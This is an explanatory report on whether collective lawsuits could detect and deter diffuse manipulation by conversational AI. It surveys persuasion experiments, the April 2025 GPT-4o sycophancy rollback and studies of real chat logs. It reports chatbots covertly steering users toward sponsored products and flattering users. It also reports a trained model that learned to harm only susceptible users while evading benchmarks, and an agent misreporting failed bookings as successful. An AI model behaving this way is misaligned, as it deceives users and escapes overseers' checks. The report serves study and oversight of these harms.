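# Can collective litigation detect and deter diffuse manipulation by conversational AI?

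## What diffuse manipulation is and how collective lawsuits work

A conversational AI, or chatbot, is a system built on a language model that talks with users in ordinary language. People ask chatbots which phone to buy, whether a rash needs a doctor and whether they were right in an argument. The largest services have hundreds of millions of users. Diffuse manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits users' judgement and is spread over so many people that the harm to each is small. One possible response is collective litigation, which means lawsuits brought for many people at once.

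Suppose a shopping chatbot serves 100 million people. When someone asks for a kettle, it slightly favors the ones that earn the company a higher commission, and each user ends up with a purchase that is $2 worse than unbiased advice would have produced. Together, the users lose $200 million. None of them would notice, because the kettle works, the conversation was pleasant, and nobody sees the answer the chatbot would have given without the bias. A user who did notice would not sue over $2.

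### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts accounts of it roughly into those that treat it as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. Work on AI tends to define manipulation as hidden influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts honest argument, which leads people to endorse their new beliefs, with influence that works without their full awareness or understanding. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which sets out a taxonomy of emotional manipulation by chatbots, adds that the influence serves an objective the user has not consented to and has no reason to suspect. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), the most effective kinds of manipulation leave people unaware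 of how their judgement was shaped. This is a problem for any remedy that depends on complaints, because the most effective manipulation will produce the fewest complaints.

The kettle case helps distinguish manipulation from persuasion, error and open advertising. If the chatbot says that one kettle boils faster and gives the test result, it is using persuasion, because the user can weigh the reason. If it quotes last year's prices, it is making an error. Ordinary errors vary in direction, so some users overpay, others get a bargain, and nobody consistently profits. A consistent error can look just like manipulation from outside, and only knowledge of the cause can separate them. If a recommendation is clearly labelled as paid for by the manufacturer, it is open advertising. Philosophers still argue over how much advertising manipulates its audience, but the buyer can at least see from the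 label whose interest the recommendation serves.

Secrecy cannot be the whole definition, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss, yet most people would still call them manipulative. A chatbot that pleads with a lonely user not to log off also conceals nothing. This is why the definition uses the wording "bypasses or exploits".

Some influence is unavoidable when a chatbot gives advice, but using it against the person who asked is a choice. A company accused of the kettle lean can reply that the chatbot has to mention some kettle first, so every possible answer steers somebody. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, make the same argument about cafeterias, where some dish must sit at eye level. The encyclopedia responds with the example of Jones, who cannot avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway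 car but is not therefore entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

### Three sources, one of which nobody ordered

The lean could come from deliberate design. Someone at the company decides that commission should count in ranking products, and that decision probably leaves a record in messages and code. The lean could also come from a third party. A retailer that runs its shopping assistant on another company's model can add instructions, hidden from users, to every conversation, and the company that built the model may not know about them.

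It could also come from training. After a language model has learned to write from a large body of text, its developer adjusts it using ratings. People compare pairs of answers, or users press a thumbs-up button, and the developer uses these judgements to build a program that scores answers by how much it predicts people will like them. Many rounds of adjustment then push the chatbot toward answers with higher predicted scores. This process can amplify a slight preference. Suppose raters choose a flattering answer over a candid one 52% of the time. Flattery then has the higher expected score, so a chatbot that earned the highest possible score would flatter every time. Only the developer's other rewards and any penalty for drifting too far from the original model would restrain it. Training on time spent works the same way, with longer conversations in place of better ratings.

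Such training produces sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with or flattering users when it should not. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of this fault. Sycophancy is a form of behavioural misalignment, a model's tendency to act against what its users or developer intend. The user wanted to know whether the business plan was sound, and the developer wanted an assistant that would tell the user if it wasn't. Training fitted the model to ratings that only approximated these aims.

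Some definitions of manipulation exclude flattery that nobody intended. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulative behaviour in chatbots, counts unrealistic praise as a manipulation strategy when the model uses it to build false trust and advance a preset goal. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) requires a deliberate subversion of honesty, transparency and human autonomy. The encyclopedia discusses a similar case, in which an algorithm tests versions of a website, keeps whatever raises purchases or engagement, and ends up with tactics that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One could say that manipulation needs no intent, or that this is manipulation only in a looser sense. One could also blame a designer who took too little care to prevent it.

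That last answer suits a discussion of lawsuits best, because it resembles negligence and because the user's loss is the same whether or not anyone planned the manipulation. Diffuse manipulation therefore includes unplanned manipulation. Intent still matters in court, because a fraud claim generally requires it, though many consumer-protection statutes do not.

### Claims too small to bring

Lawyers call the kettle buyer's $2 claim a negative-value claim, which means it is valid but would cost more to bring alone than it could win. The court's filing fee alone would be many times larger than $2. *Class Action Lawsuits* (Lewis and Freeman, 2018), a primer written for the US Congress, describes a case in which a million consumers lose $30 each. Few would bother to sue, and unless something else deterred the company, a $30 million wrong would go unpunished.

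A claim can also have negative value because the proof is expensive. To show that a chatbot is biased, an expert might have to ask it thousands of questions and compare the answers with a neutral baseline. If someone lost several thousand dollars to a chatbot's steering, the expert alone could cost more than that.

In an American class action, a few named people sue for everyone in the same position, and the others are usually bound by the result unless they opt out. Pooling the claims turns "relatively paltry potential recoveries into something worth someone's (usually an attorney's) labor", as a lower court put it in a passage quoted by the U.S. Supreme Court in *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997). A lawyer who earned a fifth of a $200 million fund would receive $40 million and could afford the expert.

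A real case closely resembles the kettle example. In the 1990s a tax preparer arranged short-term loans against its customers' tax refunds, often at annual rates above 100%. Borrowers alleged that the firm let them think it was their adviser while hiding that the lending bank gave it a fee for each loan and a share in the loan. There were 17 million borrowers, and a proposed settlement capped damages at $15 for one loan and $30 for several. The defendants objected that a class of millions was unmanageable. Judge Posner (2004), writing for a federal appeals court in *Carnegie v. Household International*, replied that because "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30", the realistic alternative was no suits at all.

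Cases in which a trusted adviser takes a hidden commission and each client loses very little are not new, and at least one appeals court thought them well suited to a class action. But the comparison with chatbots is imperfect. The tax preparer's fee was a standing arrangement between two firms that someone could discover and describe in a sentence, whereas a chatbot's bias exists only as a tendency across millions of conversations, no two of them alike.

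### The stages of a class action

Suppose one kettle buyer becomes suspicious and finds a lawyer. The lawyer files a complaint that names the buyer as plaintiff, describes the class and sets out what the company did wrong. The other 99,999,999 users don't have to do anything or even know about the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Class Action Lawsuits* (2024) notes that a class can include people who are unaware of their potential claims. Without that rule, class actions would be useless against hidden influence.

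The company will respond with a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim and whether the buyer has standing to sue, which requires a concrete injury. This stage is difficult because the buyer's allegations must be specific enough to be plausible, yet the buyer has to write them without having seen any company documents. The company may also invoke a class waiver, a contract term in which users gave up the right to sue together.

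If the case proceeds, discovery begins, and each side must hand over relevant documents and data. The kettle buyer could obtain commission agreements, ranking code, training records and internal test results. Judges often limit early discovery to what is relevant to the next stage.

That stage is certification, the court's decision that the case may proceed as a class action. Until then the company faces only one person's $2 claim. The federal rules require a class too numerous to join one by one, questions of law or fact that its members share, a named plaintiff whose claim is typical, and fair representation of the absent members. A class that wants money must also show that the shared questions predominate over individual ones and that a class action is superior to the alternatives. Showing that shared questions predominate calls for common proof, which is evidence that settles a question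 for all class members at once. A class that wants only a court order, such as one to remove the lean, does not have to meet those two extra requirements, but it must show that the company acted on grounds that apply to the class generally.

Courts can disagree about the same conduct. In 1996, a federal judge in Georgia refused to certify a class over the tax-refund loans because the question of whether each borrower had been deceived would dominate the case. Posner doubted that reasoning. He wrote that a court could decide once whether the defendants had run a fraudulent scheme and leave each borrower's injury to later proceedings.

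The certification ruling is often decisive, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), because a certified class can put intense pressure on a defendant to settle. A refusal can also end the case, since hardly anyone will continue alone to recover $2. The Global Legal Post, a legal trade publication, reports that US courts granted about 68% of certification requests in 2025, in whole or in part. But that figure covers all types of class action, and only those that lasted long enough to get a ruling, so it doesn't predict whether a court would certify a suit about chatbot conversations.

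Once the court certifies a class seeking money, class members get notice and a chance to opt out. Each member the parties can identify with reasonable effort must receive individual notice, whatever it costs. This is one of the easier steps when a chatbot company has an email address for each account.

The case then goes to settlement or trial, and most certified cases settle. The judge has to approve the terms to protect the class members. In the tax-loan case, the first settlement offered $25 million to 17 million borrowers, less than $1.50 each on average. The appeals court threw out the approval, worried that defendants who wanted to settle cheaply and class lawyers who wanted their fees had made a deal at the borrowers' expense. After a settlement is approved, the money goes to the lawyers, the named plaintiff and the class members. Many settlements pay only the members who ask, and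 the share who do so, called the claims rate, is likely to be low when members have to fill in a form for $2.

Other kinds of suit can cover many people. In a coordinated proceeding, one judge handles many individual lawsuits together, but each keeps its own plaintiff and damages. A state attorney general can sue in the state's name without a certified class, usually for penalties and a court order. In a representative action, the European form of collective suit, the claimant is usually an approved body such as a consumer association rather than an injured person.

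### Four tests

Whether any of these suits could detect and deter the kettle lean comes down to four tests.

Before there can be a complaint, somebody outside the company, perhaps a user, a researcher or a former employee, has to suspect manipulation. One person is enough, but a single conversation rarely contains a clue.

The harm can be hard to prove. A statistician might show that users as a group lost $200 million but be unable to identify any one user who lost money, because some of them would have bought the more expensive kettle anyway. Harm from flattery is even harder to prove because there is no price to measure it by. Philosophers point out that manipulation can wrong people without harming them, but this is little help to a plaintiff who has to show damages.

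Discovery could reveal the cause of the manipulation by turning up a memo about commissions or the text of a retailer's hidden instructions. If the tendency emerged from training on ratings, there would be no such document, and finding it would require testing the model itself. A case that settles before discovery would not reveal the cause.

Let *G* be what the company gains from the lean, *L* what it would pay if it lost a suit, and *p* the chance that a suit is both brought and won. A company that cares only about money will stop when *pL* is greater than *G*. If it gained the full $200 million, and one such scheme in ten ends in a successful suit, *L* has to exceed $2 billion, ten times what the users lost. When flattery grew out of training, nobody decided to steer users, so no manager would have weighed these amounts beforehand. The threat of a suit would have to work by giving the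 company a financial reason to look for the flattery before release.

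## Experiments on how far chatbots change beliefs and choices

Someone who buys a kettle on a chatbot's advice cannot see what an unbiased chatbot would have recommended, but researchers can estimate the effect of steering by randomly assigning people to a steered or an unsteered chatbot and comparing the groups. They have done this with political opinions, book choices, goodbyes to companion apps and quarrels between friends. Some of the effects are hard to distinguish from zero, but in one experiment most participants picked a product the chatbot was promoting.

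### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came closest to testing diffuse manipulation as it would happen in ordinary use. The researchers built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters from three US states, and let them get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for eight more weeks. The first group kept the ordinary chatbot. The second used one secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The third kept the ordinary chatbot and, after the eight weeks, had a single conversation with one that openly argued against their view.

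Eight weeks of covert argument moved people's answers by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit for how widely answers vary), or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, roughly ten times as much. The researchers treated one survey question, on paying everyone $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. The covert argument shifted that vote by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation shifted it by 21.

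Whether the covert effect differs from zero depends on the measure. On the three-question index, it is barely distinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost exactly zero to 0.069, and the effect is significant in a one-sided test for movement in the intended direction. On the yes-or-no question, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with no shift or a small shift in the opposite direction. The interval for the open conversation is 16.9 to 24.9 points.

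The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics about money to the home page, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. This rarity can't fully explain the small effect. Among people the argument did reach, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many opportunities to raise it shifted no more than the rest. The more likely reason is that passing remarks are weak persuasion. The sentences on basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, against 212 in the open one.

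On average, the covertly steered group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale, and were a little less willing to keep using it. Researchers can detect a difference that small by averaging over hundreds of people and comparing them with a control group, but it would not have alerted any individual user that something was wrong. Velez and colleagues considered outside auditors more promising, since they could send a chatbot the same prompts over time and watch for changes in its answers.

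A determined company's chatbot might be more persuasive than the one in this experiment. The hidden instruction was deliberately restrained, the researchers did not train the model to persuade, and the participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

### What a long conversation can do

Chatbots are much more persuasive when people discuss the subject with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, while a control group chatted about something non-political. In the first two experiments, AI raised agreement by about 14 points more than the control chat did, and elite debaters, four of them world champions,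 raised it by 8.3. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When the researchers made it write at human speed and length, it only tied with coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims persuaded more, and it hardly mattered whether the claims were true. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (correlation 0.05). Even people who know that someone is trying to persuade them are evidently poor at spotting false claims.

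When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the shift in attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months.

These experiments measure the effects of open argument, which need not be manipulation. Most of the alarming numbers about AI persuasion come from survey experiments like these. For instance, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in surveys of 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Multiplying such a result by a chatbot's total number of users would assume that every user has a conversation like those tested.

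### Steering a purchase

Shopping is different because the user raises the subject and often has no settled view. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so random choice would produce a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and the others talked to one of five leading models. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had favored any products, and which ones. Each participant's detection score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

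| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

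In the last row, which corresponds to the kettle example, the chatbot hid its persuasion. This made it considerably less effective, but about 14 percentage points more people still chose sponsored books than with the neutral chatbot, and few people could say which books the chatbot had promoted. With labels, the share choosing sponsored books fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Across the persuasive conditions, the models relied heavily on underselling the alternatives, adding caveats and describing them flatly. They rarely made things up, so a chatbot could steer a sale without making a false statement in the transcript.

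It is less clear that anyone lost anything. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction. But over 60% of participants took the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. Many of them may not have cared much which book they had, which would make them easy to steer but also mean that they may not be much worse off.

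An earlier experiment did include a worse option. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), 233 people made hypothetical financial and emotional decisions with an AI adviser, which had a hidden aim for some of them. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026), the odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, and participants still rated the advisers as helpful. Probabilities rise by a smaller factor than odds. If 20% would have chosen badly anyway, a fivefold rise in the odds would bring that to about 56%, and an eightfold rise to about 67%. That is still a big effect, but nobody had money at stake.

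*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, tested a model that was given covert goals in conversations about investments, public policy and health supplements. The 10,101 participants were in the US, the UK and India, and a comparison group read one-sided information cards instead of talking to the model. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. In the policy conversations, telling the model to use manipulative tactics raised the share of its replies containing such a tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but did not shift people's views any more than giving it the goal alone. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Counting manipulative phrases in a company's chat logs would therefore be a poor way to estimate how many users the chatbot had influenced.

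*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that OpenAI began piloting ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 and that the pilot reached about $100 million in annualized revenue within six weeks. In the same paper, a short request for a comparison table defeated steering toward sponsored products in twelve models, but users have to think of asking for one. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with 179 people, about half of those who saw an advertising disclosure noticed no ads.

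### Goodbyes and flattery

Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested replies collected from such apps. After a 15-minute chat, 1,161 participants said goodbye and randomly received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative ones. People who got the neutral farewell stayed another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. Those who got the most effective reply, a teaser ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"), stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. They stayed out of curiosity, and the researchers found no sign that they enjoyed the conversation more.

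De Freitas and colleagues then showed the same replies to 1,137 other people and asked, on a 100-point scale, whether the company deserved to be sued. The neutral farewell scored 16.6 and the teaser 17.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reply in which the chatbot grabs the user by the arm scored 37.4, although it held people for less time than the teaser did. People recognized the teaser as more manipulative than a plain goodbye but didn't think it was worth a lawsuit. If companies keep whichever tactic holds users longest, they may end up with the one users are least inclined to sue over.

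Users prefer chatbots that influence them through flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. The sycophantic one endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. After eight rounds of conversation, its users rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a companion experiment, 804 people who only read about a conflict shifted further.

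The effects look smaller over a longer period. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment with 1,364 people, in which those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, users of a sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their social lives than users of a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they spent no less time with other people. Another 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

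### When the model finds the susceptible few

All these experiments report averages, which can hide the fact that a chatbot treats a few users badly and the rest well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how ordinary training could produce such a chatbot.

The researchers took a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe and trained it further, over several rounds, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users told a therapist-like chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Most gave higher ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whose background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent, rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge.

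Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else proper advice. A model scores highest by telling the two groups apart, because treating everyone the same way would lose the approval of one group or the other. It can learn to do this without a programmer writing the rule. The result also held when the descriptions left out the word "gullible".

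Standard tests missed the change. With 2% of users susceptible, the model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were indistinguishable from its scores before training, possibly because public benchmarks contain none of the cues that trigger the behaviour. Random sampling could miss it too. If the model always misbehaved with the susceptible 2% and never with anyone else, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about 20 bad ones, which could pass for ordinary error. The outside audit that Velez and colleagues propose would have the same problem unless the auditors posed as vulnerable users.

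The remedies sometimes backfired. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the benchmark scores. Williams and colleagues also used another model to filter out harmful conversations. In a travel-booking setting, the chatbot then stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it began to talk users out of booking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that training models to be truthful can inadvertently reward deception that is harder to detect.

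That experiment used simulated people and models that were small even for 2024. Later experiments with real people have not settled how concentrated the harm would be. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery worked about equally well across personalities, demographic groups and attitudes to AI, and concluded that anyone can be susceptible. In the basic-income experiment, people who trusted the chatbot at the outset changed their views more than those who did not (0.060 standard deviations against 0.021), but the difference could be due to chance. The chatbots in these experiments followed the same instructions with everyone, so the results show how much people differ in their reactions, but not whether a commercial chatbot trained on user approval has learned to target those who react most.

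### From one percentage point to a total

Take the 1-point shift from the basic-income experiment and apply it to a chatbot with 100 million users. One percent of 100 million is 1 million people. That figure rests on several assumptions:

- The users resemble the participants, who were registered voters in three states and whom the researchers paid to hold at least ten conversations a week.
- Users raise money and work as often as the participants did. The 1 point already averages in the people who never met the subject, so it applies to all 100 million and not only to those the argument reaches.
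- The company argues in one direction. In the experiment the chatbot argued against each person's own view, so supporters and opponents moved opposite ways and would partly cancel out in a real vote.
- The shift lasts until the day that matters.
- The true effect is 1 point. The confidence interval runs from 1.6 million people moved the wrong way to 3.7 million moved the right way.

A bigger experiment could narrow that interval. The same design would need about 37,000 people to finish it, rather than the 2,566 who did, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point shift at the usual threshold for statistical significance. But it would still measure only the net shift. Three million people might have moved toward the chatbot's position and two million away from it. Or the whole shift might come from the most susceptible 2%, if their support rose by 50 points and nobody else's changed.

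So far this is a count of changed opinions. To get from there to harm, one also has to know what each change cost:

*total harm = number of users × share whose choice changed × loss per changed choice*

The kettle users lost $200 million in total. If the chatbot changed only 1% of 100 million purchases, each affected buyer would have to lose $200, which is more than most kettles cost. With the 14-point effect of concealed steering in the book experiment, each would have to lose about $14.50. The experiments estimate this share, but none measured the loss per changed choice in a real purchase. It is hard to say what someone loses by changing their opinion on basic income, since they may simply have learned something.

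### Long use, real stakes and real harm

An eight-week experiment is long for this field, but many people have used chatbots for years. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people for five days and found that personalized models changed how they sought advice and shared information. An earlier 12-week study of the companion app Replika, reviewed in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), had 28 participants. In a four-week experiment by Fang and colleagues, summarized in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), the version of the chatbot people received made no significant difference. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

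The stakes were also tiny: a £1 bonus, a free e-book, or an investment in a fund that did not exist. People might be more careful with their own savings, or they might rely on the chatbot more because a pension is harder to judge than a novel. Cheng and colleagues measured whether people felt like apologizing, but not whether they apologized or stayed friends.

Researchers cannot fix all of these limitations by spending more. The DeepMind team points out that deliberately causing participants real harm would be indefensible, so it used small, harmless substitutes. An ethical experiment can show that a chatbot can move people toward a bad choice, but evidence that users have suffered serious losses has to come from products already in use.

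## Manipulative behaviour observed in chatbots in use

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made the chatbot so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company published two accounts of what went wrong. Evidence of subtler or rarer behaviour comes mainly from studies of large numbers of real conversations, which usually only the companies can read.

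### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that the company scores answers in training using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal shapes how the chatbot behaves.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving newer data and memory, which lets the chatbot draw on earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

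Testing before release did not stop the update. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Such a test measures thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people use the chatbot. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-ups, so flattery would have improved its results.

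OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company chose to rely on good metrics over this vague impression, which it later called the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

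OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it hadn't drawn attention to it, and the release notes contained little detail. Users noticed anyway, complained and posted examples. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and got ChatGPT to write affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness.

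Users and the company dealt with the problem before anyone sued. The lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health came later. According to OpenAI, a California court has coordinated some of them in one proceeding.

### Would anyone have noticed a weaker version?

The update was easy to notice partly because it was sudden. Everyone got it within two days, so users could compare the chatbot with the one they had used the week before. They could not have made that comparison if the same change had arrived in small steps over a year. A milder version would probably also have passed the A/B test, and the expert testers might not have felt that anything was off.

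People are good at recognizing strong flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations above less sycophantic ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would exceed a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time. By comparison, the covert argument in the basic-income experiment barely changed how biased users thought the chatbot was.

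A weaker form of sycophancy seems to be normal. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports conversations about 30 tasks with GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.2, neither of them instructed to flatter. Another company's model rated each conversation from 1 (very critical) to 9 (very flattering), with 5 as neutral. Both chatbots scored on the flattering side of neutral on average. Because a model gave the ratings, some of this could be politeness that a person wouldn't count as flattery. But if this is a fault, most users put up with it, and there has been no reaction since like the one in April 2025.

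### What the companies' logs contain

The largest public study of manipulative behaviour by chatbots in real use is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and two outside institutions. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for those that could disempower a user. The paper defines this as leading someone to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really their own, or to actions that conflict with their values. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

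The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, which the classifier found in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these daily. Claude rarely invented things. More often, users brought a belief, such as that the authorities were watching them, and asked whether they were right. Claude agreed emphatically ("CONFIRMED"), and the users built on its answer.

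Most of these conversations contained no sign that the user had been harmed. In 0.048% of all conversations (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%), users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some of them had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users appeared to have acted against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then regretted sending it.

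Those narrow intervals only account for chance in sampling conversations, not the classifier's mistakes. Its ratings were within one severity level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, but by that standard, calling a moderate case severe counts as agreement. The study could also have undercounted, because the first filter lost about a tenth of the relevant conversations and the researchers could not see what people did after closing the chat. Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

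The rate also varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those on software development.

Users tended to like these conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. So did conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was lower than average where users had acted against their values, and these users often said they regretted it. A company that relied on ratings would therefore be more likely to notice actions that users regretted than false beliefs they had adopted.

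Anthropic's training did not reliably correct for disempowering answers. The researchers took 360 prompts written to invite such answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had a scoring program like those used in training choose among them. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked without it.

Much of what this study measured is closer to GPT-4o's unplanned flattery than to the manipulation in the kettle example, since the users asked for verdicts and scripts and the chatbot had no product to sell. This behaviour was concentrated in a small share of conversations.

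OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI published no sample size or margin of error with these estimates, and warned that they might change materially as its methods improved.

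For a service with a billion weekly users, 0.15% is 1.5 million people with signs of heightened attachment. It is unclear what that number means for a lawsuit. It describes the users' state, not anything the chatbot did, and some of them would have been lonely or unwell without the chatbot. Some are false alarms, which OpenAI says it has to tolerate to catch enough real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, that would account for 500,000 of the 1.5 million. But the figure covers a single week, and the total over a year would be much larger if different people show these signs in different weeks.

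Researchers outside the companies depend on users to share their chats. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined such logs from conversations that had spiralled into delusion. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user, in one case by saying an idea was the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". When someone raised counter-evidence, the chatbots sometimes dismissed it. The logs show how a spiral develops in much more detail than Anthropic's summaries do, but not how common spirals are, because people whose conversations went well had no reason to take part.

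### What four observers can see

All of these studies look for answers that are bad enough for a reader or a classifier to recognize individually. That method would not detect the kettle lean. Whether an observer can detect it depends on how many answers they have and whether they can compare them with unbiased ones.

| Observer | Kettle answers available | Comparison with an unbiased answer | What they miss |
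|---|---|---|---|
| One user | A handful | Only by asking elsewhere | Any lean smaller than the normal variation between answers |
| A group pooling its chats | Thousands | Only by asking elsewhere | Users who didn't volunteer |
| An outside auditor | As many as the auditor can pay for | Other models, or the same question with one detail changed | Behaviour that depends on a real user's history |
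| The company | Nearly all | The same conversations, answered by another model | Anything it doesn't measure, and what users do afterwards |

Suppose two kettles are equally good. An unbiased chatbot would recommend the one with the higher commission 50% of the time, and the company's chatbot does so 55% of the time. In ten shopping conversations, the company's chatbot would recommend the higher-commission product 5.5 times on average instead of 5. Even a user who knew the fair rate was 50% would need about 780 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias at the usual threshold for statistical significance. At one shopping question a week, that would take 15 years.

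*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who guarded against sycophancy by asking a question again while posing as someone else, reframing it, or checking the answer against other sources. The first two methods work because a chatbot that agrees with everyone will contradict itself. They would not expose the bias in the kettle example, because that bias is the same whoever asks.

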